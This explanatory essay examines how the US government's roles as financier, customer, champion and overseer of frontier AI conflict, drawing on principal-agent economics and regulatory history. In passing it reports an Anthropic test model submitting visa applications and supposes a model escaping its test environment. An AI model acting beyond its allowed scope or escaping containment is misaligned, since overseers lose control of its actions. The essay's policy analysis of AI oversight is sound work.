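# Conflicting government roles as AI promoter, customer and regulator

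## How one government comes to fund, buy, champion and oversee frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. In the United States those companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The federal government helps pay for the industry's growth, buys its products, wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and also has to judge whether the industry's models are safe. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes governments as users, investors and market shapers as well as regulators.

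Governments faced conflicts of this kind long before AI, when they both built up and regulated nuclear power, civil aviation and offshore drilling. These roles conflict because investors, buyers and promoters all have reasons to want a product released, while an overseer must sometimes block its release.

### The four roles

A government acts as a financier or owner when it puts public money or property into an industry or holds shares in it. The Trump administration has taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* (2026). Intel makes chips, not frontier models, and Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that he hoped the government would not take shares in AI companies. But a government can help finance an industry without owning any of it. In January 2026,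 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the president had directed the Pentagon to build data centres on military land and to work with the Energy Department on powering them, according to the website of the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense).

The government's role as a customer is easier to measure. Felt and Pan count 3,611 uses of AI that federal agencies had reported by April 2026, 445 of them "high-impact". The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a hub through which its staff use commercial models. The hub has 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to ExecutiveGov. A customer of that size wants the product to work soon and on its own terms. It also stands to lose a tool its staff use if a safety finding takes a model out of service.

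A champion helps an industry win through diplomacy, lighter rules or advocacy. President Trump does this openly. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he considers outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI a higher priority than answering public worries about it. His officials do not accept that this puts safety second. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He argues that falling behind exposes the country to adversaries, so speed is a form of protection. If he is right, some promotion counts as safety policy and the conflict is smaller than it looks. Even so, an argument about the country's position in a race does not help a tester decide whether a particular model is fit for release.

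An overseer tests products, writes rules, grants licences, investigates and enforces. No federal body does all of this for frontier AI, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on it. The closest thing to a specialist overseer is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, the Pentagon placed a single order worth $821 million for integration work on one of its data platforms. The comparison is crude, since the order also pays for things like cybersecurity and a service desk, but it gives some idea of the gap between what the government spends as a customer and as an overseer.

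### Who holds which role in Washington

The newest body involved is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, and an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human.

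Trump directed the Force both to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton chairs the Force. Its vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and the charter lists former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to the Hindustan Times. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

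The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is due in mid-February 2027 and must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The same few officials must therefore weigh the risks of both AI and restricting it. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, they divided the work among three committees, with Michael leading on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility.

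The Force's power to compel anyone is less clear. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, though its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force also has a working group on the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary pledge of outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. The chief executives or other leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord. El Cronista reported in early October, in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, that it did not seem to be legally binding. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

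The Commerce Department has a general duty to foster American trade and industry, administers subsidies for chip makers, and houses the testing centre. The Energy Department both promotes and uses AI. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and White House officials met representatives of 24 technology companies to coordinate on the "Genesis Mission", a presidential order that directs the department and the science agencies to adopt AI, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025).

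The table sets out the position in late 2026. A dash means that the body has no leading part in that role.

| Body | Financier or owner | Customer | Champion | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Subsidies for chip makers | — | General duty to foster industry | Model testing at CAISSI |
| Pentagon | Data centres on military land | GenAI.mil and other programmes | Removal of barriers to military AI | Its technology chief leads the Force's incident-reporting committee |
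| Energy | Works with the Pentagon on data centres | Genesis Mission | Genesis Mission | — |
| Federal Trade Commission | — | — | Its chairman's seat on the Force | Consumer-protection and competition law |
| White House | Policy on stakes such as Intel | Purchasing rules for agencies | The race with China | The Force and the voluntary accord |

These entries vary in strength. The FTC's seat on a body that promotes American leadership, for example, is a much weaker form of promotion than the Pentagon's. But every body in the table that helps oversee AI also promotes it to some degree.

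### Three forms of the conflict

The conflict takes its simplest form when one agency has two missions. An agency that the law requires both to promote and to regulate an industry is usually said to have a *dual mandate*. The Commerce Department comes close to having one, but its testing centre evaluates models without regulating them.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes from the founding memorandum. The task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement, recommend enforcement priorities, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". When it asks, the department's other units should notify it before they open an investigation involving AI or bring charges. Instructions to support the industry's growth might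 well leave prosecutors' decisions unchanged in most cases, but the worry is that they could affect the close ones.

Within a single agency, the pressure to deploy quickly often comes from what its head chooses to measure. In his January speech, for example, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to define "deployment velocity metrics" within 30 days and report on them at least monthly. He also announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as operational risks. There is a serious case for this, because a military can also lose lives by fielding equipment late. But while officials can report deployment speed every month, nobody can quantify the accidents that slower testing would have prevented.

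A common remedy is *structural separation*, which puts promotion and oversight in different organisations with different heads and budgets. This does not help much in the second form of the conflict, where one political chief can direct both agencies. CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

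The evidence here is limited, and the White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. The centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why, so a reporting line that dates from the autumn is unlikely to explain why it stopped. The centre's other troubles also predate the Force. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next after a few months.

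In the third form, one official holds two posts, and Emil Michael is the clearest case. As under secretary for research and engineering, he heads the Pentagon's work on new technology and manages its dealings with AI companies. The Pentagon's AI office has reported to him since August 2025 and became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. The barrier-removal team is also in his part of the department. As a vice chair of the Force, he is also responsible for developing the system that AI companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems.

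So a company that sells models to the Pentagon would report their failures through a system designed by Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Suppose that one of its models, already in military use, escapes a test environment. The company may hesitate to report this promptly if it thinks it will lose a contract, and Michael may be slow to treat the failure as serious if one of his programmes depends on the model. Neither need happen, and there is no public evidence that either has. There are also practical reasons to give Michael the job. His department uses these systems at scale, and Clayton has defended the leadership of the Force by pointing to its "diverse skill sets". Much will depend on whether reports also go to someone with no role in buying the models.

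Clayton runs the intelligence community and now also leads on domestic technology policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the Force partly answers Toh's concern, but it gives the head of the consumer-protection agency a second post too.

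### Private interests and capture

These conflicts between government roles should be kept separate from ordinary financial conflicts of interest, as Michael's case shows. According to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, he disclosed a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, worth between $500,000 and $1 million in March 2025, and sold it for between $5 million and $25 million on 9 January 2026. In between, the Pentagon chose xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools in July 2025, and signed a further agreement with the company on 22 December, four days after the federal ethics office had issued a certificate for the sale of his shares. The article gives his gain as $24 million, which is near the top of the range implied by his disclosures; the bottom is about $4 million. The Pentagon maintains that he followed the rules.

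The sale ended that interest, whatever one makes of its timing, but left the institutional conflict in place. Michael's department still buys from xAI, and he still has the task of building the system to which xAI will report. An official with no investments would face the same conflict. Officials can address a financial conflict by selling shares or stepping back from a decision, but only a change in the duties of the office can deal with a conflict between those duties.

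Advisers also bring private interests into government. In September 2026 Hegseth put Musk, the drone maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich in charge of a study of future warfare, and directed Michael to commission it through MITRE, a nonprofit research company. Musk's company SpaceX had won more than $8 billion in defence contracts that year, according to WXXI News's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, said of the contractors, "They all want to sell stuff." The Pentagon replied that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and will apply safeguards against conflicts of interest.

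*Regulatory capture* is the state in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. People use the phrase loosely. When large technology companies asked Congress to write the Commerce testing centre into law, the National Review opinion piece *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) called it "classic regulatory capture". Michael now makes a related complaint, that some people are stirring up fear of AI in ways that could lead to decisions favourable to established companies. Both may be right about motives. But industry support alone is weak evidence of capture, because a company might back a tester it expects to be lenient or one it expects to be competent. Better evidence would be a run of decisions that favoured the industry at the public's expense. A government with several roles can make such decisions without any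 lobbying, because its own programmes create the pressure to do so.

### Leniency and harshness

Most people who discuss these conflicting roles assume that they make a government too lenient with AI companies. An overseer may go easy on a company because the army depends on its model, because the state owns its shares, or because the president wants it to beat a Chinese rival. Favoured companies would gain the most from this leniency.

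The same arrangement can also make a government too hard on companies it disfavours. An official who controls purchases and has a say in safety policy can use his power over one to get his way in the other. Michael argued in September against regulating AI before release and for holding companies responsible under existing law when their products fail. He has also vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. These positions are compatible, but together they leave the government largely free to decide what counts as cooperation.

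These overlapping roles make the motives behind even a reasonable act hard to judge. The first case before the Force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that week the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate delay in reporting such incidents. Any competent overseer might have given the same warning, but one of those leaders is a senior official at the Pentagon, which had been in dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute influenced the warning, but neither outsiders nor Anthropic has a good way to check.

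### Four views

There are four main views about what to do. The first is that safety oversight belongs in a separate body with its own head and budget, which the officials who promote or buy AI can't control. The second is that the roles should stay together, because the people who fund and use the technology understand it best and one official can be held accountable for the whole trade-off. The third is that the government should use its position as a buyer to write safety conditions into contracts without waiting for Congress. The fourth is that the government's own power over AI companies is the greater danger, and that the law should narrow what any official can do to them.

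These views differ partly on values and partly on questions of fact. One question is whether industries became safer because governments split the regulator from the promoter or because of other changes. Another is whether an overseer loses expertise and access when it moves away from the people who build and buy the technology. The views also depend on how much federal contracts can influence companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, and on whether governments are lenient in regulating what they own or profit from. The fourth view depends most on how often officials have used safety or security powers against a company for some other reason, which is hard to study.

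## The case for separating safety oversight from promotion

One argument for separating safety oversight from promotion is that an agency with both jobs will put too much of its effort into promotion, because promotion produces results that people can see. Separation is easy to justify if officials are corrupt or companies have captured them, but this argument is stronger because it applies even to honest officials who care about safety.

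When an agency makes a company fix a dangerous model before release, nobody can tell what harm the fix prevented, even though the company knows exactly how many weeks it lost.

### How effort moves to the visible task

Economists call this the *multitask problem*. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduce it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and drill pupils in basic skills. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

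In a simple version of the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only the first. The worker spends t₁ hours on the first task and t₂ hours on the second. The employer sees a signal x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. How tiring the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task.

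The worker therefore gives each extra hour to the task that pays more for it, and will do both tasks only if they pay the same. But the second task pays nothing extra because nobody can measure it, so any bonus on the first will draw all of the worker's attention away from the second. An employer who needs both tasks done has to set α to zero and pay a flat salary.

This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work among tasks as the employer asks. They use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which a contract can't easily specify.

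In practice, one task rarely displaces the other completely. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. Hegseth's monthly deployment metrics instead strengthen the reward for deployment, the task that was already easier to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A government can't reward safety work accurately if it can't measure it, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly doesn't want to weaken the rewards for promotion.

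It could also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer dividing many tasks between two identical workers. They find that each task should belong to only one worker, and that if the workers are to put in different amounts of effort, one should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without drawing the second away from work that is harder to measure.

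Applied to government, this argument gives the best theoretical case for separation. One agency would promote AI, and the politicians in charge could press it for results as hard as they liked. Another would oversee safety with a steady budget that didn't depend on quick results. Promoters would also benefit, because they would no longer have to hold back for the sake of safety work in the same office.

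However, extending this result from workers to agencies is a large extrapolation. The result also assumes that the employer can group tasks in any way, and Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that some tasks, such as producing goods and maintaining their quality, cannot always be separated. Promotion and oversight might be such tasks if only the people who build or buy an AI model understand it well enough to test it.

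### A staffing example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. An agency has 100 staff, with p working on promotion and s on safety, and society values their work at √p + √s. Because of the square roots, each extra person on a task adds less than the last, so neglecting either task is wasteful. Society does best with 50 people on each, which gives a value of about 14.1.

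The head of the agency gets full credit for promotion but only 40% of the credit that safety work deserves. She therefore maximises √p + 0.4√s, and moves people between the tasks until one more person would earn her the same credit on either:

1/(2√p) = 0.4/(2√s), so √s = 0.4√p and s = 0.16p.

With 100 staff, that puts about 86 people on promotion and 14 on safety. The value to society falls from 14.1 to 13.0.

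The total loss is only 8% because the value of the promotional work rises from 7.1 to 9.3, which partly offsets the fall in the value of the safety work by almost half, from 7.1 to 3.7. The result depends heavily on how visible safety work is. If safety work earned only 10% of the credit it deserved, the agency would leave about one person on it, and the total value would drop to 10.9.

Separation can correct this without making safety work any more visible. If 50 of the staff move to a new agency that works only on safety, its head will keep all 50 on that task even if she gets little credit for it, because she has no other work to give them.

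But Congress and the White House would have to decide to give the new agency 50 people. If they also get only 40% of the credit for safety, they will divide the money between the two agencies just as the head of a single agency would have divided her staff, and safety will again get 14 people. Separation does change who makes the choice and how openly. An agency head can move people between teams without anyone outside noticing, but a cut to a separate agency's budget is easier for its supporters to see and oppose.

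The main reply to the case for separation is that a government could make safety work more visible instead. Suppose the original agency published its test results, and this raised the credit for safety from 40% to 80%. Its head would put 61 people on promotion and 39 on safety, and the value to society would be 14.06, less than 1% below the best possible. In this example, publication achieves nearly everything a split would without moving staff to another department.

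Publication also reduces the value of a split. Before publication, separation would be worthwhile if the resulting losses to society, such as lost expertise and poor coordination, were less than 8% of the value of the work. Afterwards, they would have to be less than 0.6%. These numbers are invented, so a real government can't use them to find its own threshold, but they illustrate how the case for a split gets weaker as safety work becomes easier to see.

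This is a good reply, but it assumes that the agency will publish. An agency that also promotes the industry has reasons to withhold an embarrassing result. CAISSI no longer publishes its evaluations and, whatever its reasons, it was free to stop. Publication is a weak substitute for separation if officials can end it whenever they like, so publishing would need to be a duty that the promoters can't suspend.

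Test results are also an imperfect measure of safety. An agency that gets credit for published tests could run many easy ones and neglect slow investigations that might find something unexpected, much as the teachers might drill their pupils in basic skills. Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model attack computer networks, are too dangerous to publish in full. Publishing results would probably earn the agency more credit for its safety work, but the public would still not see some of the most important work.

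### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Few officials receive bonuses like those in the model. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the theory to American agencies, which Congress and the president reward or punish more crudely, such as by changing their budgets or powers or summoning their heads to unpleasant hearings. He concludes that agencies will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without industry capture, even in an agency that shares Congress's aims, because Congress can't be sure the agency shares them and has to judge it by what can be measured.

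The conflict between the goals matters as much as the difficulty of measuring them. Where one task makes another easier, an agency has good reason to do both. Some AI safety work also helps promotion, since finding a fault early may help a company sell a more reliable product. But the two goals conflict when a finding would delay a release or take a model out of service. If Biber is right, an agency with both roles might do plenty of useful testing and still fail in those cases.

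His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to provide timber while also looking after wildlife, water and recreation. Timber was easy to count, unlike wildlife. In principle the service could have solved the problem by finding better ways to measure the condition of wildlife. Biber argues that its culture hindered this, because its employees came from a profession centred on timber and the service trained newcomers to see the work the same way.

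This is a bigger problem for the publication argument than the occasional suppressed report. Before an agency can publish a good measure of safety, someone has to develop one, and people who see promotion as their real job may never do that. Biber thinks a new agency can build its mission around a goal that is hard to measure, and perhaps hire specialists who would not have joined the old one.

Some of the Forest Service's neglect came from obeying Congress, though, which kept asking it for more timber. The same could be true of AI. If the president and Congress care more about speed than caution, an agency that neglects safety is doing what they want, and they could give a separate safety agency the same instructions.

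Biber is cautious about breaking up agencies. He mentions the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress split because its work on developing nuclear power seemed to make it a poor safety regulator, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had both served immigrants and enforced the law against them. But he calls the role for such splits "likely quite limited", because many goals are too closely connected. If separate agencies ran logging, mining and recreation on the same land, another body would have to settle their disputes and would face the same conflicting goals. The White House would be in the same position if it had to settle disputes between an AI promoter and an AI overseer.

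One alternative Biber discusses is itself a mild form of separation. The agency that runs a programme keeps its staff and expertise, but an agency with a different mission can block some of its decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has this role when other federal agencies plan projects that might drive a species to extinction. An AI overseer could have a similar power over the Pentagon or the Commerce Department without taking over all of their testing. But Biber notes that such arrangements can produce a great deal of litigation.

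Some statistical evidence supports the worry about mixed missions. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. The analysis suggests that this is largely because they are more likely to face conflicting roles towards the same people or organisations. An agency would face such a conflict if it helped an AI company to expand while deciding whether the company's model was safe.

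The comparison can't show what would happen if Congress divided a particular agency, because governments may give the most programmes to agencies whose work was already difficult. Carrigan also warns that separating conflicting missions inside one organisation can lead to neglected goals or coordination failures. His earlier formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), shows that combining missions can be better than separating them when their tasks need coordination.

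### Reputation and collusion

Officials also care about their next job, and an agency's mission affects how outsiders judge their work. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) finds that multiple missions weaken the incentives officials get from their careers, and weaken them more when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing.

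An official with one task has a good reason to do it well, because people will take the result as a sign of ability. If an official has several tasks, a poor result on one may only mean that they spent their time on the others, so good work on any single task does less for their reputation.

Suppose an agency tested a model that later caused a serious accident. If the agency also promoted AI, its head could say that she had weighed the danger against the risk of falling behind China. She might be telling the truth, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish a careful judgement that turned out badly from a careless one. The head of a body responsible only for safety would find it harder to excuse the accident.

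Dewatripont and his co-authors also find that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy as a result. That matters for AI because an overseer needs some freedom from politicians to report bad news about a company they favour. On this argument, Congress can more safely give that freedom to an overseer with a narrow mission, because it can more easily judge how the overseer has used it.

A regulator responsible only for safety can be too cautious. The harm from approving a dangerous product is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one, because the people who would have benefited may never know. Biber notes that the law requires the Food and Drug Administration both to keep unsafe drugs off the market and to review new ones promptly. A separate AI regulator would probably need a similar duty to avoid delay, although that would bring back a little of the conflict that separation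 was meant to remove.

Another reason for a government to divide power is that regulators may be willing to strike private deals with the company they oversee. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks and sources of information among several regulators can protect the public, even if none of the regulators is especially public-spirited. A regulator who has only some of the information about a company can conceal less for it than one who has all of it, and can't promise what the others will report.

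The result depends on assumptions about the deals, including that the regulators make offers the company would accept whatever its private characteristics. It also concerns dividing regulators from one another, so it would support letting two bodies, such as a technical tester and a consumer-protection agency, examine the same frontier model. It gives much less support to moving a single tester out of a department that promotes the industry. Two regulators would probably not help much if both answered to a president who wanted a problem hidden.

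### What writers on AI propose

Proposals for independent oversight of AI differ on whom the overseers should be independent from. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, is concerned mainly with independence from the industry. In May 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might set up a working group of officials and technology executives to plan reviews of new models, she objected that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She pointed out that the Commerce Department's testing centre described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

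Hatheway accepts that the centre's security evaluations may be rigorous, but she doesn't consider them independent of industry influence. She wants a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits to test models before and after release and publish the results. The institutes would have their own computing resources and stable funding. This would separate oversight from promotion while also making test results public, as critics of separation recommend. Governments would still provide some of the money, possibly by redirecting existing technology subsidies, so the institutes would need protection from their public funders as well as from companies. She hopes contributions from philanthropists would reduce the influence of any one funder.

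Other writers start from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some treat the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. According to Hatz, several authors, including Judge, Manheim and Ortega and their colleagues, stress the need for "a single external oversight body with a clear mandate" for tasks such as auditing or responding to incidents. Proposals in this literature also call for regulators with deep technical expertise and for monitoring throughout development, testing and deployment.

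These proposals fit well with separation but don't necessarily require it. A body can be external to every AI company and still belong to a department whose job is to help those companies grow, as CAISSI does. A clear mandate would reduce the fuzziness that worries Dewatripont and his co-authors, but it would not stop the head of the department from moving the body's staff to more visible work.

One idea that Hatz describes would address the multitask problem more directly. Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. An overseer would accept or reject each developer's case, and could cite those decisions as evidence of its work. Outsiders still couldn't count the accidents the overseer had prevented, but they could examine the reasons for its decisions. A government could adopt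 this rule with or without a separate agency.

The most detailed proposal covers a case in which the government builds the technology itself. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. The government would then be both developer and overseer, and she considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without saying whether the government should take it on.

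She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, particularly those to train new models or let AI systems do more. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed its risks. A "dedicated risk monitoring team separate from those managing risks" would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The people responsible for reducing a danger would therefore not also judge whether they had reduced it enough.

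Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, technical teams would also have to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The reports would go to the auditors and risk monitors as well as the project's leaders, so a leader who wanted to keep to the schedule couldn't simply withhold them. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone else represent them anonymously through a protected channel.

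All this would happen inside a project that probably existed to reach AGI before America's adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning that goal if they find strong evidence that they can't achieve it safely. The board could force them to stop, but only if its members were willing to use their power against the government's own project. That would depend largely on who appointed them and who could dismiss them.

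## The case for keeping promotion and oversight together

People who want one body to both promote and oversee an industry think that every safety rule has drawbacks, and that whoever sets the rule should have to answer for those too. An overseer that answers only for accidents has little reason to consider the benefits lost when it refuses approval. Supporters of a combined body don't usually think that safety matters less.

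Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks Congress was right in 1954 to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" defence and public safety. He describes asking Indonesian regulators to weigh the dangers of nuclear power against those of coal. One replied that coal was not his concern: "My job is to make nuclear power as safe as possible." If the regulator blocks a reactor and a coal plant is built instead, more people may die, but nobody will hold him responsible for those deaths.

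### How strict is too strict?

In a hypothetical example, a regulator chooses a level of strictness, x. Strictness prevents harm worth 12x − x², because the first checks catch the worst faults and later ones catch less. It also reduces other benefits by 4x, for instance by delaying products. The net gain to society is therefore 8x − x², which is largest at x = 4, where it equals 16.

A regulator who counts only harm will keep getting stricter until there is no more harm to prevent, at x = 6. That prevents harm worth 36 but loses benefits worth 24, for a net gain of 12. Going from x = 4 to x = 6 prevents harm worth 4 but loses benefits worth 8.

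A promoter who counts all the lost benefits but only half the harm would instead maximise ½(12x − x²) − 4x and pick x = 2. The harm prevented is worth 20 and the lost benefits 8, so the net gain is again 12.

The two errors are equally bad here only because the promoter counts exactly half the harm. A promoter who counted 80% of it would choose 3.5 and achieve 15.75, which is almost the best possible. One who counted 40%, the share of credit that safety work earned in the earlier staffing example, would choose 1 and achieve only 7. A government can't work out from theory which kind of promoter it has, so it has to look at how real agencies behave. Carrigan's finding that agencies with more programmes perform worse suggests that the promoter's error may often be the larger one, though his comparison doesn't measure strictness.

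The example also treats both errors as equally easy to correct. A regulator that has been too strict can relax the rules next year, but a company can't recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it. Supporters of a joint role would reply that a technological lead lost to China might be just as hard to recover.

### Tunnel vision

The best-known account of safety regulators going too far is *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, who joined the Supreme Court the following year. He argued that regulators have "tunnel vision", pursuing their own task so zealously that they lose sight of wider costs and benefits.

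Zubler's 1994 review recounts several of the book's cases. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, spending another $9.3 million on cleanup raised the number of days a year that children could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children were likely to eat it, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway. Another set of rules, on sewage disposal, would have saved one life every five years but caused ten extra cancer deaths over the same period, because it encouraged people to burn the waste.

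Breyer also compared what different rules cost per life saved. A Federal Aviation Administration rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life, and an Environmental Protection Agency rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. The aviation agency had a duty to promote flying at the time, so a supporter of joint roles might cite this as evidence, though the comparison covers only two rules, chosen to illustrate a gap. A very low cost per life may also be a sign that the agency had been too lenient, since it had left an easy way of saving lives unused.

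A safety-only mission is also just one part of Breyer's explanation. He thought the public misjudges risks, Congress responds by demanding strong action, and scientific uncertainty makes the resulting rules look arbitrary, which alarms the public further. An agency that also promoted the industry would face the same pressure from the public and Congress after a disaster.

Breyer proposed that a small central group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics, set priorities across the government's safety programmes. His model was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews other agencies' rules on the president's behalf, but he wanted the new group to have more authority, staff and scientific expertise. His diagnosis helps the case for joint roles, but he recommended a separate body and did not propose giving regulators a promotional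 role.

Devanney is right that whoever has the final say should consider both benefits and harms, but an official can count benefits without being responsible for producing them. If the law required the safety regulator in the example to give lost benefits half their true weight, the regulator would choose x = 5, for a net gain of 15 instead of 12, without promoting anything. Devanney could fairly reply that officials may ignore such a duty if an accident would end their careers but a delay would not. Whether the duty works probably depends on who can enforce it, for example by challenging a slow decision in court.

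### Devanney's three countries

Devanney also says the American plants of the late 1960s, built under the Atomic Energy Commission, produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. In 1970s France, the regulator was part of the industry ministry, and the state utility effectively set its own safety standards. Japan put its regulator in the ministry responsible for energy supply and built about 60 reactors in less than four years each on average. All three countries later made their regulators independent, and Devanney blames that for "guaranteed stagnation".

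Japan is an awkward example for Devanney, because it changed the system after the Fukushima disaster. He himself warns that if an agency gives safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology and lose its benefits. Japan closed its reactors after the accident, so the joint arrangement may have deprived the country of some of the cheap power he attributes to it.

His French case is weak for a different reason. By his own account, France had almost finished replacing fossil fuels in its electricity supply before it made the regulator independent, so it had less left to build. The American decline is harder to assess, since much else changed for nuclear power around the time of the 1974 split.

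A joint agency is Devanney's second choice. He would prefer a compensation scheme, under which companies would have to pay for the harm they caused and the market would therefore reach the right balance. He defends the double role only for governments that insist on having officials decide that balance.

### The administration's case

The Trump administration also wants to pursue leadership and safety together. In a CNBC interview on 30 September 2026, days before his appointment as head of the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton promised a "whole-of-government approach" like the one America took to flying: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, had promoted both investor protection and capital formation, meaning companies' ability to raise money. *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence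 Force'* (Asianet Newsable) reports these remarks and his view that existing product-liability and consumer-protection laws can deal with harm from AI.

The securities example is a good one because its two aims usually support each other. People invest more readily when they trust a company's accounts. Some AI safety work has the same effect, since customers want models that behave predictably. But the commission doesn't depend on the products of the companies it polices the way the Pentagon depends on AI models, and it doesn't need any particular company to beat a foreign rival. A whole-of-government approach also doesn't require a joint agency, because a president can ask one department to promote AI and another to oversee it.

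Clayton also argues for staying ahead of adversaries because "being first will better enable us to address those risks", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. This is plausible, since a government whose own companies build the most capable models has a chance to study their dangers before anyone else can exploit them. But using that chance requires skilled testers who can report bad news. The argument supports investing in both leadership and testing, but it doesn't settle where the testers should work.

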